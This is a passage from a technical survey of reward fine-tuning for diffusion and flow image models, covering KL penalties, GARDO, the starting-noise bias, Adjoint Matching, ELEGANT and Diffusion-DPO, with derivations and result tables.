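| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

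On the composition and text tasks, the penalty barely changed the task score but greatly affected the other scores. The composition model trained without it lost about a third of its DeQA score and half of its ImageReward. When the penalty was included, DeQA stayed close to the original and both preference scores rose, though the aesthetic score fell slightly.

The preference task shows no such loss of quality. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with the other scores, so training on one raises them all. However, the run without the penalty lost diversity. Its images converged to a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results. With the penalty, the images stayed varied. The evidence for this is a set of example images, not a measured diversity score, and the collapse would not have shown up in any of the quality scores in the table.

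In Liu and colleagues' learning curves, the model trained with the penalty eventually reaches the same reward as the model trained without it, while keeping its image quality. They conclude that the penalty does more than slow training down, and that stopping earlier without it would not give the same result. This can't be determined from the table, because the model without the penalty might have been better at some point before it reached 0.95. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training with the penalty takes longer and that over-optimisation still occurs for some prompts.

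Speed matters because trajectory-based training already takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 24 A800 GPUs. Passaro and colleagues report training 36 to 41 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with a method that adds noise back to finished samples and learns from those instead of from trajectories.

The results also depend on a well-chosen $\beta$. Liu and colleagues tuned it so that the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. Like Manujith and colleagues, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, change the strength after training to avoid a separate run for each value. For a fine-tuned model at the optimum, the score differs from that of the reference by

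$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E_q\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\big],$$

where the average runs over the images that the reference could still produce from $x_t$. Replacing the logarithm of the average exponential with the average of $r/\beta$ makes this difference proportional to $1/\beta$. One can then imitate a penalty weight of $\beta/\lambda$ by multiplying the difference between the two models' drifts by $\lambda$ while sampling. The approximation is good when the possible final rewards differ by much less than $\beta$, and becomes unreliable at high noise levels, where very different images are still possible.

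### GARDO's objection to a uniform penalty

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual penalty also blocks changes that developers want. As the model improves, it moves away from the fixed reference, so the penalty grows and can dominate the loss. The reference is also usually imperfect, and keeping the model close to it discourages abilities that the reference lacks.

Their argument starts from the reward-weighted distribution, under which the relative frequency of two images is

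$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{q_0(x)}{q_0(y)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reward ranks the two images correctly, the exponential favours the better one, and a larger $\beta$ only weakens that effect. He et al. conclude that only images with misleadingly high rewards need a penalty. They also object to the first factor, because it keeps an image rare if the reference seldom produces it.

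Whether that is a fault depends on why the image is rare. If the reference model rarely generates ten giraffes because it is bad at counting, the penalty preserves a weakness. But the penalty can also usefully discourage smeared backgrounds, which the reference rarely generates because photographs rarely have them, and which a reward for counting doesn't measure. The formula treats both cases alike, so a method needs more information to distinguish them.

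GARDO gets this information from two other reward models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the others gets a value of $0.95-0.25=0.70$. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest values, about 10% of the batch, and raises or lowers this percentage when the average value leaves its recent range.

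This gated penalty is no longer a KL divergence between the two models, so it does not bound the endpoint KL. It may still restrain the other 90% of images, because the same network generates every image and a correction learned on some affects the rest.

GARDO's second change is to replace the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds a threshold, and otherwise after 100 gradient steps. In a run of 2,000 steps, the reference is therefore replaced about 20 times or more. Each penalty limits only the drift since the last replacement, and the divergence from the original reference can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences between replacements. For example, if a Gaussian model with fixed variance drifts by 0.1 nats between replacements, always in the same direction, its mean moves 20 times as far in 20 rounds as in one, and its divergence from the original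 reference reaches 40 nats.

GARDO adds a separate incentive for variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between the image and its nearest neighbour in the group, measured in the features of the vision model DINOv3. A good image that closely resembles another therefore contributes little to the update. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it doesn't reward bad images for being unusual.

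### What the gated penalty achieved

He and colleagues tested the method on the composition and text tasks, again with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They measured diversity as the average distance between the DINOv3 features of images generated from the same prompt. This quantifies the loss of diversity that the Flow-GRPO paper showed only in pictures. The table gives their results after 2,000 steps on composition. HPSv3 is another model of human preferences. Both GRPO runs in the table omit division by the standard deviation.

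| Run | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity incentive | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty preserved diversity almost completely and gave the best preference scores, but its task score was 14 points lower than GARDO's. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that a penalised model reaches 0.95 if it trains for longer. GARDO reached 0.95 within the 2,000 steps and had the highest diversity, though its PickScore and HPSv3 were slightly below those of the original model. On text rendering after 600 steps, the gap was smaller, with GARDO scoring 0.92 and the ordinary penalty 0.86. Their preference scores and diversity were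 similar.

Without the diversity incentive, the gate and the moving reference gave a clearly lower HPSv3 and lower diversity than the original model. They reduced over-optimisation compared with no penalty, but did not prevent it. Much of the full method's advantage therefore comes from the diversity incentive, which is unrelated to the KL divergence.

It is also unclear how much the choice of images matters. GARDO applied $\beta=0.04$ to about a tenth of the images, so the average weight was about 0.004, less than half the weight in the ordinary run. A run that penalised a random tenth would separate the benefit of selecting suspicious images from that of a lighter penalty, but the published tables don't include one. GARDO also uses two of the scores that He and colleagues present as unseen, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, to choose which images to penalise, so PickScore and HPSv3 are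 the fairer tests.

He and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences when all images in a group have similar rewards. Removing the division had a small effect by itself. For GRPO without a KL penalty on the text task, it raised diversity from 18.15 to 19.37 and HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, but lowered text accuracy by one point. Diversity and HPSv3 remained well below the original model's scores.

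GARDO compared more favorably with the ordinary penalty when He and colleagues combined it with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that does not use trajectory probabilities. It scored 0.95 on GenEval after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17. The ordinary penalty at the same $\beta$ reached 0.90 after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 of 10.04. Neither penalty prevented a large loss of diversity, which fell from 21.84 in the original model to about 14 in both cases.

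A counting experiment tests most directly whether a fixed reference blocks new abilities. He and colleagues trained on prompts with one to nine objects and tested on ten, where the original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with $\beta=0.04$, 27% with $\beta=0.01$ and 28% without a penalty, while GARDO reached 38%. The stronger penalty clearly limited learning, but the weaker one barely affected accuracy on the new task, even though it lowered accuracy on the training task from 77% to 56%. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, a model trained on two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts with five or six. A model can therefore learn abilities it mostly lacked despite a fixed reference, if the penalty is weak enough for the task.

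## Adjoint Matching and the bias from fixed starting noise

The training methods described so far use noisy gradients and stop early, so they only approximate their objective. But with most samplers, even a model that exactly maximised expected reward minus $\beta$ times the path-wise KL would not generate the reward-weighted distribution $p^*$. The optimum is biased because the starting noise is fixed and the finished image partly depends on it.

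### The optimal distribution over trajectories

Suppose first that we could choose any distribution over trajectories, including a new distribution for the starting noise. The derivation of $p^*$ then works unchanged for whole trajectories, and the optimum is

$$p(x_{0:T}) = \frac1Z\,q(x_{0:T})\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}.$$

The weight depends only on the finished sample, so summing the probabilities of all trajectories that end in $x_0$ gives exactly $p^*(x_0)$. However, the starting noise is no longer Gaussian, because noises that tend to lead to high rewards become more frequent.

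A real sampler draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian before the network does anything, and training cannot change that draw. The objective therefore splits into a separate problem for each $x_T$. Each has an optimum of the same form, but with its own normaliser:

$$p(x_{0:T}) = \frac{q(x_{0:T})\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_T)}, \qquad Z(x_T) = \mathbb E_q\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big].$$

Adding up the trajectories that end in $x_0$ now gives

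$$p_0(x_0) = q_0(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb E_q\left[\frac{1}{Z(x_T)}\,\Big|\,x_0\right].$$

The last factor is the starting-noise bias. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls it the initial value function bias, because $\beta\log Z(x_T)$ is the value of the starting noise $x_T$. This value is the highest penalised reward that any model can reach from $x_T$. The factor is small for images that come from high-value noises, so the model produces too few of these images.

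### A sampler with two starting noises

Suppose there are only two starting noises, each drawn half the time. Under the reference, the first leads to a dog with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9, and all other images are cats. The reward factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 4 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Half of the reference's images are dogs, so their share under $p^*$ is $2/(2+0.5) = 80\%$.

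With fixed starting noise, the normaliser for the first noise is $0.1\times4+0.9 = 1.3$, so its share of dogs rises from 10% to $0.4/1.3\approx31\%$. The normaliser for the second is $0.9\times4+0.1 = 3.7$, so its share rises from 90% to 97%. Each noise still occurs half the time, so the optimal model produces about 64% dogs instead of 80%. The second noise already produces so few cats that its share of dogs can barely increase, and the model cannot draw that noise more often.

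The result depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the image. If both noises led to a dog half the time, the optimum would be 80% dogs from each, and so 80% overall. If the first always gave a cat and the second always a dog, the share of dogs would stay at 50% whatever the reward.

In this example, lowering $\beta$ until the reward multiplies the weight of dogs by 14 would give the fixed-start optimum the correct share of dogs, 80%. But no choice of $\beta$ corrects the whole distribution. Suppose the dogs from the first noise are terriers and those from the second are poodles. The reference produces nine poodles for each terrier, and $p^*$ keeps this ratio because all dogs have the same reward. The fixed-start optimum has about 3.2 poodles per terrier at a factor of 4 and 1.6 at a factor of 14, so correcting the share of dogs makes the ratio of breeds less accurate.

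For Gaussian data, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculate the bias exactly. Let the reference generate $\mathcal N(0,1)$, let the reward be $-(x-a)^2$, and let $\psi$ be the squared correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample. With $\kappa = 2/\beta$, the fixed-start optimum has

$$\text{mean}\;=\;\frac{\kappa(1-\psi)}{1+\kappa(1-\psi)}\,a, \qquad \text{variance}\;=\;\frac{1+\kappa(1-\psi)^2}{\big(1+\kappa(1-\psi)\big)^2}.$$

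At $\beta=0.5$ and $\psi=0$, the mean is $0.8a$ and the variance is 0.2, the same as for $p^*$. At $\psi=0.5$ they are $0.67a$ and 0.22, and at $\psi=0.9$ they are $0.29a$ and 0.53. Stronger dependence on the starting noise keeps both the mean and the variance closer to those of the reference.

### Learning the starting distribution

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias by training the starting distribution together with the network. The penalty then includes the KL divergence between the new and old starting distributions, which is zero when the start is fixed. The optimum is the unrestricted one, with starting density $q(x_T)Z(x_T)/Z$. In the dog example, the optimal model draws the first noise 26% of the time and the second 74%, which gives 80% dogs.

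At this optimum, the distribution over histories given a finished sample is the same as under the reference. The history term in the decomposition of the path-wise KL is therefore zero, so the path-wise KL equals the endpoint KL.

Their algorithm, ELEGANT, has three stages. In the first, it generates samples from the reference model and trains a network to predict the value of a starting noise. Computing the exact value requires averaging $e^{r/\beta}$, which is numerically unstable for small $\beta$, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the reward instead. This approximation is exact only if the spread of rewards around the prediction is the same for every starting noise. In the dog example, it leads to 81% dogs.

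The second stage trains another diffusion process to generate the new starting noise. This process begins at a single fixed point, so there is only one normaliser and no bias. The third stage holds the starting distribution fixed and trains the denoising network by differentiating through the whole sampling run. Generating an image requires running both processes. An error in the learned values gives the wrong starting distribution.

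As printed, the paper's combined objective gives the starting-noise term half the weight it needs. A model that optimized this version would draw the second noise 89% of the time, and 90% of its samples would be dogs. The theorems and the three-stage algorithm use the correct weight. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) later treated the theory rigorously and extended it from KL to the wider family of f-divergences.

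Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT on fluorescent proteins and on eight-letter DNA sequences, where the reward was a learned prediction of how strongly the sequence binds to a protein. They compared it with a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, and with guidance, which leaves the network unchanged and adds gradients from a reward model during sampling. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another.

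| Task and model | Reward | Path-wise KL | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein, reference | 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Protein, guidance | 0.94 | 624 | 2.1 |
| Protein, reinforcement learning with KL | 0.96 | 95 | 2.0 |
| Protein, ELEGANT | 0.98 | 32 | 2.2 |
| DNA, reference | 0.45 | 0 | 5.3 |
| DNA, guidance | 0.81 | 709 | 2.5 |
| DNA, reinforcement learning with KL | 0.98 | 110 | 2.2 |
| DNA, ELEGANT | 0.98 | 82 | 2.5 |

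The DNA task also tested over-optimisation directly, because the true binding strength of every sequence is known. Without a KL penalty or a learned starting distribution, the model reached a predicted reward of 1.0 but a true reward of only 0.76, and it generated the same sequence every time. ELEGANT and reinforcement learning with the penalty both reached a predicted reward of 0.99, with true rewards of 0.88 and 0.84 respectively. On images, with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and an aesthetic reward, ELEGANT learned faster than reinforcement learning and had a lower KL than training without the penalty.

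These comparisons do not isolate the effect of learning the start. The run without KL drops both the penalty and the learned start, and the reinforcement-learning run also uses a different training algorithm. The DNA figures suggest that training ended far from the optimum at which the path-wise and endpoint KLs agree. If the reference produced all 65,536 eight-letter sequences about equally often, a model that always produced the same one would have a KL of about 11 nats over sequences. Most of the 82 nats must then come from changes in the path or in the continuous representation of the letters.

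### Making the sampler forget its starting noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the Gaussian start and change the sampler. If the finished sample is independent of $x_T$ under the reference model, $Z(x_T)$ is the same for every starting noise and the bias disappears. A noise schedule with this property is called memoryless. To remove the dependence on $x_T$, the sampler must add a lot of fresh noise early on, before the content of the image is settled.

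For diffusion models, the ordinary DDPM sampler ($\eta=1$) is memoryless when noising destroys the data completely. For flow matching on the straight path, $\eta=1$ corresponds to $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$, and the stochastic step given earlier becomes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[2v(x_t,t)+\frac{x_t}{1-t}\right]+\sqrt{\frac{2th}{1-t}}\;z,$$

which uses twice the predicted velocity.

Other schedules also meet the independence condition given by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, though they present this one as the only one that works. In continuous time, any fixed positive $\eta$ meets the condition on the straight path, because the noise is still infinite at the start. The optimum with $\eta=0.5$ therefore also reaches $p^*$, as long as one keeps sampling with $\eta=0.5$.

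Developers can change the sampler after fine-tuning only if $\eta=1$. At the optimum, the paths leading to a given finished sample have the same distribution as under the reference model, and at $\eta=1$ this is the distribution of the ordinary noising process run backwards. The fine-tuned sampler's states are therefore distributed like samples from $p^*$ with Gaussian noise added. The optimal network outputs the exact score of that noised distribution, and an exact score produces the same distribution of images regardless of how much fresh noise the sampler adds. Developers can therefore train with the stochastic sampler and then generate images with the faster deterministic one. At $\eta=0.5$, the optimal network does not output an exact score, which is why the network in the earlier Gaussian example produced a different mean with each sampler.

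A sampler can't add infinite noise in practice. Dandapanthula and Boffi note that the schedule is numerically unstable near the start and that practical samplers depart from it, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues offset theirs slightly to avoid dividing by zero. Such changes can leave the finished samples dependent on the starting noise, and the formula for Gaussian data shows by how much. Suppose the data follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the sampler adds no fresh noise during the first tenth of the path. The starting noise then explains 1.2% of the variance of the finished samples at $\eta=1$, but 34% at Flow-GRPO's noise level of about 0.49. Less noise can work in theory, but it makes the result much more sensitive to how the sampler handles the first steps.

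### Adjoint Matching

Once the schedule is chosen, the penalised objective is a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a randomly moving system. The reference network and the fresh noise move the state, and fine-tuning adds a push at every step. This push, measured in units of the step noise, is the shift $h_t$ from the derivation of Girsanov's formula. The path-wise KL is the average of $\sum_t\frac12\|h_t\|^2$, so the task is to raise the final reward with small pushes.

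The best push points in the direction that increases the value $V(x_t,t) = \beta\log\mathbb E_q[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t]$ fastest, and for small steps it equals $\sigma_t\nabla V/\beta$. We cannot compute $V$ directly, because it averages over all the images that could still result from $x_t$.

The adjoint estimates the required gradient from a single trajectory. Keep the fresh noise fixed, move $x_t$ slightly, and record how the final reward minus the remaining penalties changes. One pass backwards along the trajectory gives this derivative for every step. The exact calculation includes derivatives of the fine-tuned network. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the terms involving derivatives of the push average to zero at the optimum, and they leave them out. What remains is the lean adjoint. In discrete form, with $\mu_q(x_t)$ for the mean of the reference's next state,

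$$\ell_0 = \frac{\nabla r(x_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \ell_t = \left(\frac{\partial\mu_q(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\ell_{t-1}.$$

The reward gradient at the finished image gives the direction in which to change the pixels to increase the reward, and each backward step converts this into a direction for changing the previous, noisier state.

Training repeats a short cycle. The current model generates trajectories with the memoryless schedule, the backward pass computes $\ell_t$, and a least-squares loss fits the push $h_t$, written out here in terms of the scores, to $\sigma_t\,\ell_t$:

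$$\sum_t\left\|\frac{b_t}{\sigma_t}\big(s_p(x_t,t)-s_q(x_t,t)\big)-\sigma_t\,\ell_t\right\|^2.$$

The trajectories and targets stay fixed during the update, so the method doesn't have to store the computations of a whole sampling run. It needs a reward with a gradient, so the reward can't be, for example, a program that counts objects.

We can check this with the earlier Gaussian example, where the reference generates $\mathcal N(0,1)$. A reward with $r(x)/\beta = 2x$ makes $p^*$ equal to $\mathcal N(2,1)$. The reference's drift at $\eta=1$ is $-x$, so the gradient of $r/\beta$, which is 2, shrinks to $2e^{-u}$ when carried back to noise level $u$. This equals the difference between the two scores found earlier, and every trajectory gives the same target. With a neural reward, the targets vary between trajectories, and the fit averages them.

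Before training reaches the optimum, the lean adjoint is not the true gradient of the objective. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes it as a surrogate that keeps the same optimal solution. The paper also derives a version of the loss for arbitrary noise schedules. With a different schedule, the bias returns whenever the final sample depends on the starting noise.

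*A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) splits the loss into the variance of the targets, which no network can reduce, and a remainder. If the trajectories came from the optimal model, the remainder would be the path-wise KL from the optimal model to the fine-tuned one. Because the optimal model is unknown, in practice the trajectories come from the model being trained.

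### What the experiments showed in 2024

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model with ImageReward as the reward. They trained each method three times on 40,000 prompts, for roughly the same time, and tested it on 1,000 others. DRaFT differentiates the reward through the final sampling steps (here, the last 1 or 40), while ReFL applies the reward to a clean image predicted partway through sampling. The table gives scores for the deterministic sampler. ClipScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, and diversity is the average distance between images in the feature space of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

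| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT, last step | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT, last 40 steps | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| Full adjoint, $\beta=1/12{,}500$ | 29.49 | 18.98 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\beta=1/1{,}000$ | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
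| Adjoint Matching, $\beta=1/12{,}500$ | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

Adjoint Matching matched prompts best and had the highest PickScore. Its lead over DRaFT on HPSv2, a preference model not used in training, was within the standard errors, but DRaFT with one step lost far more diversity. The model with the weaker penalty still lost about a third of the original model's diversity. With the same objective, schedule and training time, the full adjoint reached lower scores, which suggests that the regression loss made training more efficient.

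The evidence for the memoryless schedule itself is weaker. Every method in the table used it in training, so the comparison cannot show how another schedule would have affected the images. The direct evidence is a one-dimensional example in which constant noise led to the wrong distribution and the memoryless schedule led to the right one.

The image experiments also don't test whether the model reaches $p^*$. At $\beta=1/1{,}000$, DPOK's penalty weight for the same reward model, $p^*$ is so concentrated on the highest rewards that a model near it would be unlikely to retain three quarters of its diversity. Sampling errors were also considerable. The original model's ClipScore was 28.32 with the deterministic sampler and 24.15 with the memoryless one, although the two should in theory produce the same images.

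### Later changes to the target and its weight

Training with a fixed penalty weight can fail when the reward is unreliable. Dong and colleagues tested QAM, which applies Adjoint Matching to robot controllers and uses a learned prediction of success as the reward. On a simulated task of moving a can, QAM's loss grew beyond $10^{20}$ and its success rate fell from over 80% to near zero, even with limits on gradient size. They attribute this to the exponential in the reward-weighted distribution. If the predicted reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the optimal distribution can differ from the correct one by up to $2\varepsilon/\beta$ nats, so a small $\beta$ magnifies small errors. Their method keeps the memoryless control problem and adjusts the penalty weight during training.

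*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* avoids the path-wise penalty because of the starting-noise bias. Its method generates images with the reference model, keeps each with probability $e^{(r(x_0)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and trains on the accepted images with the ordinary denoising loss. The accepted images follow $p^*$ whatever noise they came from. In the dog example, the method would keep every dog and a quarter of the cats, which gives 80% dogs. When $\beta$ is small, it would reject nearly everything, so in practice such methods keep a fixed fraction of the best images, which amounts to optimising a reshaped reward.

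Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, change the form of the objective. For each step they compute the logarithm of an importance weight,

$$\log w = \log\frac{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}+\frac{r(x_{t-1})}{\beta}.$$

If the fine-tuned step equals the reward-weighted step, $\log w$ is the same for every possible $x_{t-1}$. Training therefore minimises the variance of $\log w$, which can be computed without the unknown normaliser. The minimum is the same regardless of which distribution the samples come from, whereas estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the current model.

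Ou and colleagues prove that the variance and the KL objective have the same gradient on samples from the current model, so the variance-based loss has the same starting-noise bias when computed on those samples. A one-step sampler with the two noises above would again settle at 64% dogs.

Ou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward and tested it on 100 prompts. Their method needs a reward for noisy images as well as finished ones, and they tried two ways of defining it. The first raised HPSv2 from 0.237 to 0.282, compared with 0.268 for GRPO, but DreamSim diversity fell from 0.439 to 0.292, below GRPO's 0.322. The second reached an HPSv2 of 0.272 with a diversity of 0.367. They acknowledge that both their method and GRPO are prone to reward hacking. In this experiment, the choice of reward for noisy images mattered at least as much as replacing the KL objective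 with a variance.

### One regression behind many methods

For small steps at $\eta=1$, $b_t$ is approximately $\sigma_t^2$, so the Adjoint Matching loss asks the fine-tuned score to equal the reference score plus $\ell_t$. *Reward Score Matching* shows that many other methods fit the same pattern. Leaving out a term that some of them use to stay close to the previous version of the model, their common loss is

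$$\mathbb E\Big[C_t\,\big\|s_p(x_t,t)-\big(s_q(x_t,t)+\gamma_t\hat\Psi_t\big)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $\hat\Psi_t$ estimates $\nabla V/\beta$, and the weights $C_t$ and $\gamma_t$ set how much each noise level counts. Methods that look unrelated differ mainly in how they compute $\hat\Psi_t$.

ReFL predicts the clean image from $x_t$ and takes the reward gradient there. This is cheap and varies little, but at high noise levels the prediction is an average of many possible images, and its gradient can be badly wrong. Policy-gradient methods such as DPOK and Flow-GRPO instead multiply the final reward by the fresh noise drawn at the step:

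$$\hat\Psi_t = \frac{\sigma_t}{\beta\,b_t}\,r(x_0)\,z_t.$$

A single estimate of this kind is very noisy, especially near the clean image. At $\eta=1$ its spread is proportional to $1/\sigma_t$, so the estimate is ten times as noisy at $\sigma_t=0.02$ as at $\sigma_t=0.2$. *Reward Score Matching* proves that the estimate is correct on average, though the proof averages over trajectories from the optimal model.

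In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, the least biased estimate was not always the most accurate for a given amount of computation. Looking only part of the way ahead often gave a smaller error than running the sampler to the end, because it introduced less randomness. The small networks that two earlier methods used to correct their estimates contributed almost nothing.

The paper then uses these findings to redesign existing methods. For rewards without a gradient, the redesigned method generates several continuations from the same noisy image, with more of them at the noise levels that matter for the reward. Composition is mostly settled early in sampling, so for GenEval the method concentrates on high noise levels. It scored 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO. The compute estimate relies on data read from a published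 graph rather than a rerun of the baseline, and the paper does not compare how far the two models drifted from the reference on this benchmark. For rewards with a gradient, the redesigned method evaluates the gradient on finished images and gives high noise levels more weight, which made the reward rise faster in the paper's experiments.

The common loss does not remove the starting-noise bias. *Reward Score Matching* takes the optimal distribution at every noise level to be proportional to the reference distribution times $e^{V/\beta}$. At the first noise level, this contradicts a fixed Gaussian start unless $V$ is the same for all starting noises. Avoiding the contradiction again requires a memoryless sampler or a learned start. The paper also states that its redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking, and that its framework does not cover methods that learn from a stored set of human preferences,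 such as Diffusion-DPO.

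## Diffusion-DPO: learning from preference pairs without a reward model

The methods described so far need a reward function that can score new images as the model generates them. Human preferences, however, are usually stored as image pairs, each labeled with the image a person preferred. Diffusion-DPO, introduced by Wallace and colleagues in 2023, trains directly on such pairs. Its loss has no reward model or separate penalty term, although its derivation starts from the path-wise KL. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out that derivation before proposing a change to it.

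### Preferences as differences in reward

The Bradley–Terry model converts rewards into probabilities of preference. For a preferred image $x_0^w$ and a rejected image $x_0^l$ made from the same prompt, it assumes

$$\Pr(x_0^w \text{ preferred to } x_0^l) = S\big(r(x_0^w)-r(x_0^l)\big), \qquad S(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two images with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better image a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it.

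One can fit a reward network by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices under this preference model. Manujith and colleagues describe PickScore as a network trained this way. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from language-model training, avoids the need for a reward network by expressing the reward in terms of the model being trained.

### Solving for the reward

Diffusion-DPO assigns a reward $R(x_{0:T})$ to the whole trajectory and takes the reward of an image to be the average of $R$ over the histories that lead to it. For the objective of expected $R$ minus $\beta$ times the path-wise KL, the optimal path distribution is $q(x_{0:T})\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$, as in the previous section. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

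$$R(x_{0:T}) = \beta\log\frac{p(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{0:T})} + \beta\log Z.$$

Every fine-tuned model is therefore optimal for some reward on trajectories, and the log ratio tells us which one. The normaliser $Z$ is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two trajectories for the same prompt. (With a fixed Gaussian start, the cancellation requires a memoryless sampler, such as the DDPM sampler that Diffusion-DPO assumes.) Inserting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model and taking the negative logarithm gives a loss for each pair:

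$$-\log S\left(\beta\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(x^w_{0:T})}{q(x^w_{0:T})}-\log\frac{p(x^l_{0:T})}{q(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right).$$

The average is taken over histories by which the fine-tuned model could have produced the two images. By the decomposition of the path-wise KL, the average log ratio for an image equals $\log(p_0/q_0)$ plus the divergence between the two models' histories for that image. If both networks are exact scores, that divergence is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO on finished images.

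### Two approximations

The log ratio of a trajectory is a sum over $T$ steps, which equals $T$ times the average over steps. Computing the whole sum for every pair would take too long, so Diffusion-DPO moves the average outside the log-sigmoid and trains on one random step at a time. Because $-\log S$ is convex, the new loss is an upper bound on the original by Jensen's inequality.

The bound can be loose. If a pair has two steps with arguments 3 and −1, the loss at their average is 0.31, while the average of their losses is 0.68. The two values are equal only if every step has the same argument.

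The second approximation is in the histories, the noisy states through which the fine-tuned model would have reached a given image. Sampling them exactly would require running the model's sampler in reverse, which is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO adds Gaussian noise to the stored image, as in pretraining. The noised states have the right distribution if the fine-tuned network gives the exact score and $\eta=1$, but training does not ensure this.

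Forward noising also makes the terms easy to compute. Given the clean image and $x_t$, the noising process determines a Gaussian distribution for $x_{t-1}$. Averaging the log ratio of the two models over this Gaussian leaves the difference between two KL divergences, one from the Gaussian to each model's step. All three distributions have the same variance, so each divergence is a squared distance between means, which is proportional to a squared error in the predicted noise. With $\epsilon$ for the noise added to both images, the final loss is

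$$-\mathbb E\log S\Big(-K\Big[\big(\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_p(x_t^w)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_q(x_t^w)\|^2\big)-\big(\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_p(x_t^l)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_q(x_t^l)\|^2\big)\Big]\Big).$$

The derivation gives $K=\beta T w_t$, where $w_t$ is half the step's relative increase in signal-to-noise ratio. In practice, Li and colleagues fold $T$ and $w_t$ into one constant, which they still call $\beta$. With this change, the loss would no longer weight the steps as the path-wise KL does, even on the right states. The change also explains why published values of $\beta$ are so large. For their own method, Li and colleagues use 2,000 with Stable Diffusion v1.5, 6,000 with SDXL and 100 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

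Each update on a pair takes four network evaluations, two for each model, and no sampling. This makes it practical to train on a dataset as large as Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 851,000 pairs, excluding ties.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that at some noise level the fine-tuned model's squared error on the preferred image is 0.95 and the reference's is 1.00. On the rejected image, the errors are 1.02 and 1.00. With $K=20$, the argument of the sigmoid is

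$$-20\,\big[(0.95-1.00)-(1.02-1.00)\big] = 1.4.$$

The implied probability of the recorded choice is $S(1.4)\approx0.80$, and the loss is about 0.22. Before training, the two models are identical, so the argument of $S$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$.

The fine-tuned model has become better at denoising the preferred image and worse at denoising the rejected one, but the loss depends only on the difference between these changes. If its errors were 1.10 and 1.17, the argument would again be 1.4 and the loss 0.22, even though the model had become worse on both images.

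The gradient shows how the reference restrains training. Writing $u$ for the argument, the gradient of the loss is

$$K\,S(-u)\;\nabla_\theta\Big(\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_p(x_t^w)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_p(x_t^l)\|^2\Big).$$

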